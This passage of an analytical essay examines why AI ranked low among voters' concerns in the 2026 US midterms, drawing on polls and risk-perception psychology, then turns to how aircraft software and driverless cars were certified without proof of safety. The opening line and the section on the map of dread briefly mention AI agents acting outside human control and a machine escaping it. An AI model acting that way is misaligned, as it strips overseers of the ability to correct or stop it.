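There is little sign that September's news about AI agents acting outside human control pushed the issue up the list. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters on October 10–12 to name the most important problem facing the United States, again in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%, followed by presidential leadership with 14% and the economy with 12%. AI had no category of its own and only 2% of answers fell under "other", so at most about 2% of voters named AI, unless the pollster filed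 answers about it under another heading.

In Gallup's last reading before the election, taken October 1–19, voters rated the economy, health care and the Iran war as the most important issues in their vote for Congress (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). Pew's findings on the economy were similar, with 84% of registered voters calling it very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

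On election day, the Associated Press published a survey covering all 50 states and about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That left about three in ten voters for all other issues combined. Roughly half of voters also called the cost of living and government corruption crucial to their choice for Congress (EconoTimes, *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose*, 2026).

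These results are good evidence that AI did not dominate the election. They are weaker evidence that it had no influence, because a voter who chose the economy as the top issue may still have rejected a candidate over AI.

### Is there a limited supply of worry?

One popular explanation is that people can worry about only so much at once. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, applied this idea of a "finite pool of worry" to climate change. According to the theory, when people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others, even if those other risks have not changed. An American frightened by grocery prices and a war would then worry little about AI.

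The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test the theory, since a frightening new risk suddenly faced everyone. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents even considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

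Sisco and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. Attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but people who worried more about the pandemic did not worry less about the climate. This makes sense, because someone reading about a virus can't read about sea levels at the same time, but there is no obvious reason why fear of one should reduce fear of the other.

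The polls on AI allow a rough version of the same test. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who named war in the Middle East as the top problem rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April. If the war had used up people's worry, concern about AI should have dropped, but YouGov found 45% concerned about extinction that spring, compared with 43% the previous June. The two YouGov polls were nine months apart, so an earlier rise could have hidden a drop in the spring, but the result fits the pandemic studies.

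A limit on attention is more plausible, and it would explain why almost half the public worries about AI but almost nobody names it as the top problem. It can't be the whole explanation, though. Between May and July, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 37% to 28%, which should have left room for other concerns. Mentions of immigration rose from 8% to 12%, but technology stayed under 0.5%.

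### Distance, parties and powerlessness

Perhaps AI ranks low because its worst harms have not happened yet. In the same 2006 article, Weber argued that people react more strongly to risks they have experienced than to risks they know only from descriptions. Discussing *The Argument*'s poll, Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs similarly suggest that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see AI's effects in their own lives.

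They point out that voters oppose a ban on automating jobs in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. This only partly supports the explanation, because most respondents don't work in either industry. The result suggests that people respond to harm they can see, whether or not it happens to them.

If distance is the main reason, priorities could change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had protected abortion rights across the country. He says polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI salient in the same way. The comparison is good, but it also suggests that the effect of a crisis may not last. Only 1% of Americans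 named abortion as the country's top problem in Gallup's July 2026 survey.

Politicians may also have given voters little reason to think about AI. Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters trust that party much more than its rival to handle it. The party then has a reason to keep talking about the issue, and voters hear about it more. Neither American party owns AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had only a small lead on AI. By contrast, in a September poll by the health research organisation KFF, 42% of registered voters trusted Democrats on health care costs and 22% trusted Republicans.

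It is unclear whether voters rank AI low because no party is identified with the issue, or the reverse. Parties may ignore AI because voters don't care about it. Senior congressional staff don't expect it to decide many votes, since only 6% of them placed AI or data centres among voters' top three issues in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

It's also hard to know what an ordinary person could do about AI. Nobody can buy protection from a superintelligent machine the way someone worried about burglary can buy a better lock. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who feel threatened and see no effective response tend to manage their fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject. This could well apply to AI, but it doesn't easily explain political priorities in general. Ordinary Americans can do very little about the Iran war either,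 yet 64% counted it among the most important issues in their vote. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress*, report that voters of both parties want the next Congress to focus on ending the war.

The war suggests that time matters more than power or physical distance. Iran is thousands of miles away, but the fighting is happening now.

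### Data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. These are the part of the AI industry that can be built near someone's home. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches at Quinnipiac's business school, as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported it.

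PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* shows angry meetings in several states. At one in New Jersey, a woman tells officials to end a project, resign or face legal action. Local critics say data centers are loud, lower the value of nearby homes, and use so much energy and water that utility bills go up. Concern about AI's environmental impact also grew nationally over the year before September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

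Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* attributes much of the opposition to data centres to concern about the cost of living. Many people connect data centres with higher electricity bills, and candidates have presented the two as a single affordability issue. This has in effect tied an AI issue to the one voters already cared about most. Brookings adds that the opposition also draws on wider fears about AI, including the loss of jobs and human agency.

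The data-centre case counts against the idea that an issue needs a party to own it, because opposition comes from both sides and candidates took it up anyway. The case fits the other explanations better, but it doesn't show which of them is right. A data centre is nearby, it will affect people soon, and a local board can refuse permission, and any of these could explain why people protest. A useful comparison would be a proposed data centre that residents had no legal way to stop. If they protested just as much, powerlessness would seem a poor explanation for the silence about other AI risks.

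Strong local feeling has not made data centres a leading national issue either. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Data centres therefore scored a little under two-thirds as high as Iran, while AI in general scored a little over half as high as the Iran war in AP-NORC's survey. The two surveys asked different questions, so the small gap between these ratios means very little. A specific place and a bill seem to make people much more willing to act, but they may do much less to raise the issue's national ranking.

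People who protest against data centres do not necessarily want safer AI. A family that blocks one because of the noise may be happy for the company to build the same model in another state.

### Can a low ranking be reasonable?

People who give AI a low priority may be judging correctly that other harms are more certain. Extra federal subsidies for health insurance expired at the end of 2025. According to EconoTimes, KFF estimated that people who received subsidies would have to pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan in 2026. A family whose premium has more than doubled knows how much it is losing and that Congress could change this, but it doesn't know how much it stands to lose from AI or whether Congress could prevent it.

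The usual reply is that a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a certain but smaller one. Whether it does depends on the chance. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys put the risk of extinction from AI at either 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on the answer format. Multiplying each by a population of about 340 million gives the expected number of American deaths:

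0.02 × 340 million = 6.8 million

340 million ÷ 30 million ≈ 11

If the risk of extinction is 2%, a law that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 68,000 lives on average, and it would be strange to rank it below grocery prices. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, the same law would save about a tenth of one life on average, and almost any other issue deserves more attention. Someone who accepts the smaller number can therefore easily defend the low ranking, but the 27% who told *The Argument* that extinction was likely would find it much harder to defend. They might reasonably answer that they don't trust their estimate enough to act on it, but that suggests they did not hold the belief very firmly.

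A better defence, which applies only to voting, is that a vote can't affect an issue on which the candidates agree. If two candidates have the same policy on AI and opposite policies on health insurance, a voter who considers AI the greatest danger in the world should still choose between them on health insurance. This defence works for AP-NORC's question, which was about voting, but not for Gallup's, which was about the country's problems, because AI could still be the most important of those.

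People may also reasonably leave a distant problem until it gets closer, as they do with most things. Voters who were angry about the end of *Roe* could respond at the next election. They could do the same if AI caused mass unemployment or a serious cyberattack, but not if it caused human extinction.

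## How do people judge risks that nobody can measure?

Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because they have records of many past fires. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so voters have to judge the danger in some other way. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares attitudes in Germany and China, distinguishes two ideas of risk. The first combines the probability of a harm with its consequences, both of which are hard to model for AI. The second is the threat people feel when they think about the harm, which researchers can measure with rating scales. Psychologists have studied the second kind since the 1970s, and their best-known theory suggests that people would be very frightened of AI.

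### What behaviour reveals

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident records which risks people accept, rather than asking them. He argued that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so the records should show that balance. He estimated the benefit and the risk of death for various activities, and separated the risks people chose from those imposed on them. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

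The figure of 1,000 is based on very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, point out that Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and that he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily. When they fitted new curves to his data, the two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap. They also question his estimate that electricity was worth about $1,000 a year to each American, since another reasonable method gives $100. Under Starr's cube rule, a benefit ten times smaller makes the acceptable risk 1,000 times smaller. That change alone would move electricity from the involuntary curve to the voluntary one.

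Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk affect whether people accept it. If so, people should be much more willing to tolerate a chatbot they chose to use than AI that someone else imposes on them. Opposition to local data centres fits this pattern, although residents may simply object to the noise and the bills.

People's behaviour is poor evidence of how they judge the larger risks of AI. Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has accepted its mistakes, and perhaps some loss of privacy, but not a risk of human extinction, because they would face the same risk if they stopped.

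### The map of dread and the unknown

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about risks. Their study founded the psychometric paradigm, which explains perceived risk by the qualities people attribute to a hazard. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), using almost the same wording.

The study's 75 American participants considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery and nuclear power. One group rated each item's risk of death and another rated its benefits. Both groups gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others relative to it. Everyone then rated all 30 risks on nine seven-point scales. Five of the scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well scientists know it, and whether skill or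 care can prevent harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Averaging the answers gives a table with 30 rows and nine columns, and many of the columns rise and fall together. The hazards people dread are mostly those they think will be fatal (a correlation of 0.75) and will kill many people at once (0.68). Factor analysis uses such correlations to replace the nine columns with a few underlying scores. With two scores, and each rating measured from its column's average, the approximation is

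rating of hazard *i* on quality *j* ≈ *a*ⱼ*D*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ*U*ᵢ

Here *D*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are the hazard's two scores, while *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ show how strongly each quality reflects them. Researchers called *D*ᵢ "dread" because it goes with catastrophe, fatality and lack of control, and *U*ᵢ "unknown" because it goes with risks that are new, delayed and poorly understood. Plotting the two scores gives a map of hazards. In his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, Slovic reported that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people think it is and the more they want it strictly regulated.

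These are some of Fox-Glassman and Weber's average ratings:

| Hazard | Involuntary | Controllable | Catastrophic | Dreaded | Unknown to science | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 2.19 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 2.47 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 2.68 | 6.00 | 4.49 | 2.10 | 34 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.04 | 4.41 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 2.15 | 50 |
| Smoking | 1.66 | 5.03 | 2.36 | 2.69 | 1.86 | 56 |
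| Food colouring | 3.47 | 4.18 | 2.56 | 2.06 | 3.23 | 17 |

People rated nuclear power and flying as equally catastrophic, but they rated nuclear power as almost twice as risky. One likely reason is that people choose to fly. Smoking doesn't fit the theory well, because people didn't dread it much but still rated it very risky, knowing that it kills.

People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered greater, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In the repeat, those correlations were only 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from chance. People rated handguns the greatest risk, at 77, yet on average they judged the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable. That average may hide strong disagreement, but it is still a reason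 not to assume that people who think AI is dangerous want it made safer.

The theory has other weaknesses. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the theory leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, and that novelty matters little. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that for Covid-19, mpox and their vaccines, the nine qualities did not always reduce to dread and the unknown. The map also describes averages, so it can help explain why people fear reactors more than bicycles, but not why one neighbour fears AI and another doesn't.

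### Where AI belongs on the map

In theory, people should see the risks of AI much as they see those of nuclear power. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as a typical example of a new hazard that people feel they can't control. AI would also affect people who never chose to use it, and its worst outcome would be as catastrophic as that of any other hazard. According to *Risk Within Reason*, society often gives too much weight to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little to voluntary risks such as driving and diet. On that basis, we would expect people to overreact to AI.

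Many people are very worried about AI. Rafe and colleagues used answers to nine questions from an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,255 American adults to group respondents with similar views. The largest group, 43%, was mostly "very concerned" about harms such as job loss and the misuse of personal information. Another 29% were mostly "extremely concerned" about all six harms listed. The least worried group made up 11%.

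But these are everyday harms, and people can worry about them without dreading them. In YouGov's 2026 survey, about twice as many people said they felt "cautious" about AI as said they felt "scared". *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* notes that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. A University of Zurich study found that people clearly distinguish abstract scenarios from specific, tangible problems, and take the tangible ones particularly seriously.

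AI therefore probably has at least two places on the map. A chatbot that helps with homework is voluntary, familiar and easy to switch off, so it sits nearer to a bicycle than to a reactor. A machine that escapes human control has all the qualities people dread, but hardly anyone thinks of such a machine when a pollster asks about AI. This would explain much of the puzzle. Psychologists have also proposed several reasons why people might not be very afraid even of a machine that escapes human control.

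### Liking AI and getting used to it

People who use the affect heuristic judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it. The usual evidence for this, described in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), is that people tend to see useful technologies as safer and risky ones as less useful. On its own, this pattern could just mean that many useful things are safe.

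In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power, then asked about both. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although they had read nothing about risks. The good news had apparently improved their general feeling about the technology, and they used that feeling to judge its safety.

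If this happens with AI, people who enjoy using it should think it less dangerous. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Most users had positive opinions of AI's abilities and impact, while most non-users had negative opinions of both. But people who dislike AI may avoid it for that reason, and the sample was unusual in that 93% used generative AI, leaving only about 60 non-users. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) similarly found that, among 139 students, mostly in computing, those who saw more risk in AI applications were less willing to adopt them.

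In YouGov's 2023 poll, however, frequent users of AI were much more concerned about extinction than people who never used it. In Yu and colleagues' study, students specialising in AI-related fields were more worried about named risks but also more willing to adopt AI. Perhaps a pleasant experience with a chatbot makes its ordinary faults seem less serious, while its abilities make a much more powerful system easier to believe in.

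New risks seem worse than old ones, so familiarity should also reduce fear over time, but the evidence for this is weak so far. AI has become far more common since 2023, yet concern in Pew's surveys has barely changed overall and has risen among adults under 30.

### No disaster to remember

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their survey in August 2013, a month after an airliner crashed short of a San Francisco runway and a gunman killed several people in Florida. On a seven-point scale from risks that kill people one at a time to catastrophic ones, respondents rated small aircraft and handguns about two points higher than respondents had in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that recent news contributed to the increase.

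People can't recall an AI disaster of comparable size, so the availability heuristic predicts that they will worry mostly about harms they have seen or read about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite prominent warnings from scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. These few identifiable deaths apparently did more to interest people in regulation than several years of warnings about human extinction.

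Li and colleagues' survey tests the idea in more detail. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, based mostly on reported incidents. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for a safe recipe, and Waso suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts. Each participant saw one scenario, with or without the failure, and those who didn't see the failure had to say what might go wrong. In their answers, 28% mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned invented facts, both of which users can see on a screen, but few mentioned how developers collect data or their failure to explain a model's limits.

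Participants rated misuse by people as more likely than most other failures, although it was not what they had mentioned most often. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays called it very likely, but only one person said the same of Waso replying to a student with gibberish. Only about 20 people saw each version of a scenario, so the details are uncertain. Still, if people simply treated whatever came to mind first as most likely, their ratings should have matched their earlier mentions more closely. Li and colleagues suggest that news reports of misuse influenced the ratings.

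Another reason for the low sense of danger is that people in the same survey thought physical harms, such as injury or death, were less likely than other kinds. They may well be right, since physical harm is also rare in reported incidents. One participant said they would never ask AI for a recipe in the nut-allergy case because it could be a matter of life and death. People may expect few deaths partly because they expect others to be equally careful.

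Describing a concrete situation doesn't always make people more worried. Yu and colleagues asked students to rate 12 named risks, such as bias and autonomous weapons, and then described ten uses of AI without naming what could go wrong. The students were much more concerned about the named risks. In Li and colleagues' survey, by contrast, scenarios brought up dangers that people hadn't mentioned when asked about AI in general. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues asked their participants to look for a problem, whereas Yu and colleagues' students could rate a smart-home assistant without thinking of one. Even people with technical training may need someone to name a danger before they worry about it.

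Availability can't explain everything, because films have vividly depicted AI catastrophes for decades. Almost half of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about extinction from AI, though they had no such disaster to remember. An imagined example seems enough for people to express concern in a poll, but it is much less certain whether it is enough to make them act.

### Too many deaths to imagine

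People's feelings often barely change with the size of a harm. In a study published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have based their answers on the image of a single bird covered in oil.

Human extinction is the extreme case of a risk that nobody can measure. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between the second and third outcomes is by far the greater, because extinction also prevents all future generations. Most participants saw a greater difference between the first and second. More of them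 agreed with Parfit when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

For AI, this predicts that people will find extinction only a little more alarming than a very large accident. No existing poll tests this properly. In YouGov's 2026 survey, far more people were very concerned about AI helping to create weapons than about extinction, but they may think extinction is much less likely. A proper test would give all respondents the same probability and vary only the number of deaths.

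Insensitivity to scale is probably part of the explanation, since people don't worry a thousand times more about a thousand times more deaths. But it can't be the main part, because it doesn't explain why people would worry less about extinction than about deepfakes.

### Avoiding the thought of death

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction fail for three psychological reasons. First, according to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, for example by dismissing the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve itself very quickly. Third, people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

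A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested which messages motivate people. It used 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

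The result can help a campaigner choose one advertisement, but it does little to explain why extinction came last. The method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so one would have come last even if all of them had moved people to act. The survey also did not measure fear of death or understanding of exponential growth, so it cannot show that either caused the result.

Other evidence counts against death avoidance in particular. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although both are about mass death. The researchers think the theme of children did well partly because people remembered teenagers who had killed themselves. In a 2023 YouGov poll, most Americans said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, so the thought of everyone dying doesn't stop people from expressing concern. Terror management theory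 is also in some doubt, because a large project called Many Labs 4 failed to replicate one of its classic experiments, although other researchers dispute the analysis.

Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the nuclear objection and reply that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The answer is reasonable, but it supports their third reason rather than their first, because it implies that people can face the idea of mass death when they have some experience to connect it with.

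Underestimating exponential growth is a better explanation for why few people expect AI to improve itself rapidly. Yet most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast, and they can think so without understanding exponential growth. Personal relevance has the most support of the three reasons, since it fits both the success of the messages about jobs and children and the response to the suicides. The researchers mostly work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in the choice of message. But they are worried about extinction themselves, and had no obvious reason to hope that the message about it would come last.

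### Has fear of AI become partisan?

All these explanations leave out the influence of groups. According to the theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept or reject claims about danger depending on how well the claims fit their group's values. Someone who distrusts big business will readily believe that a factory is poisoning a river, while someone who admires free enterprise will want more evidence. Both may be intelligent and well informed. The theory builds on a 1982 argument by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that societies choose which dangers to fear.

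In 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues studied how people judge the risks of nanotechnology, which most Americans then knew little about. People with different cultural values had similar opinions of the risks when they received no information, but disagreed along cultural lines when they read the same balanced information. If AI follows this pattern, explaining its risks more widely could divide the public.

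In August 2024 there was little sign of such a division. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict which of their groups a person belonged to from ten characteristics, including age, income, party and ideology. The model scored 0.025 on a scale where 0 means that the characteristics don't help. They also found that people who were more alarmed about AI tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other local road hazards as more serious, which they take as evidence that worldviews shape both concerns. This seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because Douglas and Wildavsky expected people to fear some dangers and dismiss others, according to their values. People who rate everything as more serious may just be anxious, or may tend to choose the strongest answer on a form.

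Party differences have since grown, and they may have changed direction. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* links conservative views to dislike of AI and suggests that political differences widen when the stakes are high. In Rafe and colleagues' data, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be in the most alarmed group. By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that the risks were very serious.

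These surveys asked different questions, so the reversal is less certain than the gap. But people's deepest values rarely change in two years, while a party's message can, so the gap looks more like a response to politicians than a clash of worldviews. As of spring 2026, the two parties were about equally concerned about extinction, the part of the subject on which American politicians have given their voters the fewest cues.

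### Do people want proof?

When ordinary people say what they want done about AI, they mostly talk about who is responsible. Li and colleagues asked people who should address the potential harms, and 49% named governments and regulators, 47% named AI companies and 12% named users. People asked for regulation, guardrails and clearer warnings. Many also seemed comfortable with an imperfect product, as long as users knew it could make mistakes.

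The older research suggests that people care less about scientific certainty than about control. Of the nine scales, the closest to proof is how precisely science knows the risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought science understood nuclear power better than food colouring, but rated nuclear power almost four times as risky. They also gave nuclear power the lowest score for control of all 30 hazards. But they thought science understood all 30 fairly well, so the study can't show how people react when scientists admit that they don't understand something, as may be the case with AI. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that trust in science affects perceived risk more than trust in people and institutions does, so hearing that developers can't explain their own models may raise perceived risk more than the older results suggest.

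People also judge risks by how fairly they are shared. In later psychometric studies, hazards scored higher on dread when some people benefited while others bore the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar divide over AI in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, where people with lower incomes were more concerned about its negative effects. Of those surveyed, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

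Rafe and colleagues say that trust explains who thinks AI drives better than humans, but their figures only partly support this. The least worried group trusted AI most and rated its driving most highly. But the moderately sceptical group had the lowest opinion of AI as a driver, even though fewer of them distrusted AI with important decisions (46%, compared with 79% of the most alarmed group). People can apparently distrust AI in general and still think it would drive better than humans.

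A formal guarantee would still require trust, because hardly anyone could check a proof about an AI system. Most people would have to rely on whoever checked the proof and whoever decided what it should prove. If the company selling the system did both, the 42% who doubt its motives would have little reason to feel safer.

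## How did aircraft, medicines and reactors come to be accepted without proof of safety?

Regulators approve airliners, medicines and reactors without a formal guarantee that they won't kill anyone, relying instead on other kinds of evidence. For aircraft software they look at how carefully the developers worked, for driverless cars at crash records, for medicines at randomised trials, and for reactors at estimates built up from the failure rates of valves and pumps. All of these methods have failed at times, and all depend on conditions that AI meets only in part.

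### Aircraft software

The Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft in the United States. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The number dates from the design of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. All system faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

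(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Even a system that meets the target carries some risk. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini point out that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that only just meets the target has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure across the fleet, and an airliner has many such systems.

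No feasible amount of testing can show that software meets the target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in about 10 billion hours. They calculate how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
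|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

This system is ten times as reliable as the FAA's target requires. Ten copies of a system that just met the target would need to run for more than 11,000 years, on average, to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli say that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

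Fixing each bug as it appears has limited benefit because the worst bugs tend to show up first, leaving rarer ones that take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs and estimated that the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

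*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for some length of time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must first have run for a billion hours without failing. A tester who was confident before a short test may still be confident after it, but the test will have added very little to that confidence.

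Other evidence has limits too. If a company's ten previous projects all succeeded, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. Having several teams write the same program, so that a majority vote can overrule a mistake, improves reliability. But the teams tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs, so the gain is much smaller than if their failures were independent. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that formal proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but they knew of no such programs. The proofs of seL4 and of the libraries that Claude verified have since begun to provide such assurance.

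For aircraft hardware, the FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. This is why airliners have duplicate systems, and why engineers keep them apart so that one fire can't destroy both.

Duplication doesn't protect against a mistake in software, because every copy contains it. For complex software the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which developers write down every requirement, check that the list is complete, and verify that the design meets it. The worse the effects of a failure, the more rigorous the work must be. This should find mistakes, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote an industry standard that explicitly set no numerical requirements for software errors, because no method of estimating them was trustworthy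 enough. They describe the result as a demand for a very low failure rate followed by "some other, insufficient method of certification".

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulation and the program that checks its results were correct.

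The method can go badly wrong. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Boeing had not classed this malfunction as catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and correct it within seconds. Congress then told the FAA to make manufacturers document how quickly pilots respond to failures, and the 2024 guidance does so.

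Still, flying is extremely safe, which suggests that the practices work, even though nobody can say how well. Airlines worldwide now fly roughly 100 million hours a year, so about a decade of passenger flights provides the billion hours of evidence that testing could not.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car has an obvious standard to meet, which is the human driver. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far the cars would have to travel to show that they met it. In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the cars never killed anyone, the rule of three gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that they are no worse:

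3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Cars that are merely better than people will kill someone before then. Suppose their true death rate is 20% below the human rate. The distance needed to show that they are safer is

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the cars' rate. The value 1.645 corresponds to at most a 5% chance of declaring the cars safer when they are not, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The answer is about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are much harder to detect, and showing that cars were 5% safer would take 215 billion miles.

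Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting self-driving cars on sale. They recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. This is roughly what happened in the United States. Some states let companies run small fleets in a few cities, at first with a person behind the wheel, and the fleets grew as the companies built up driving records.

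Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has the largest record. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, and Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

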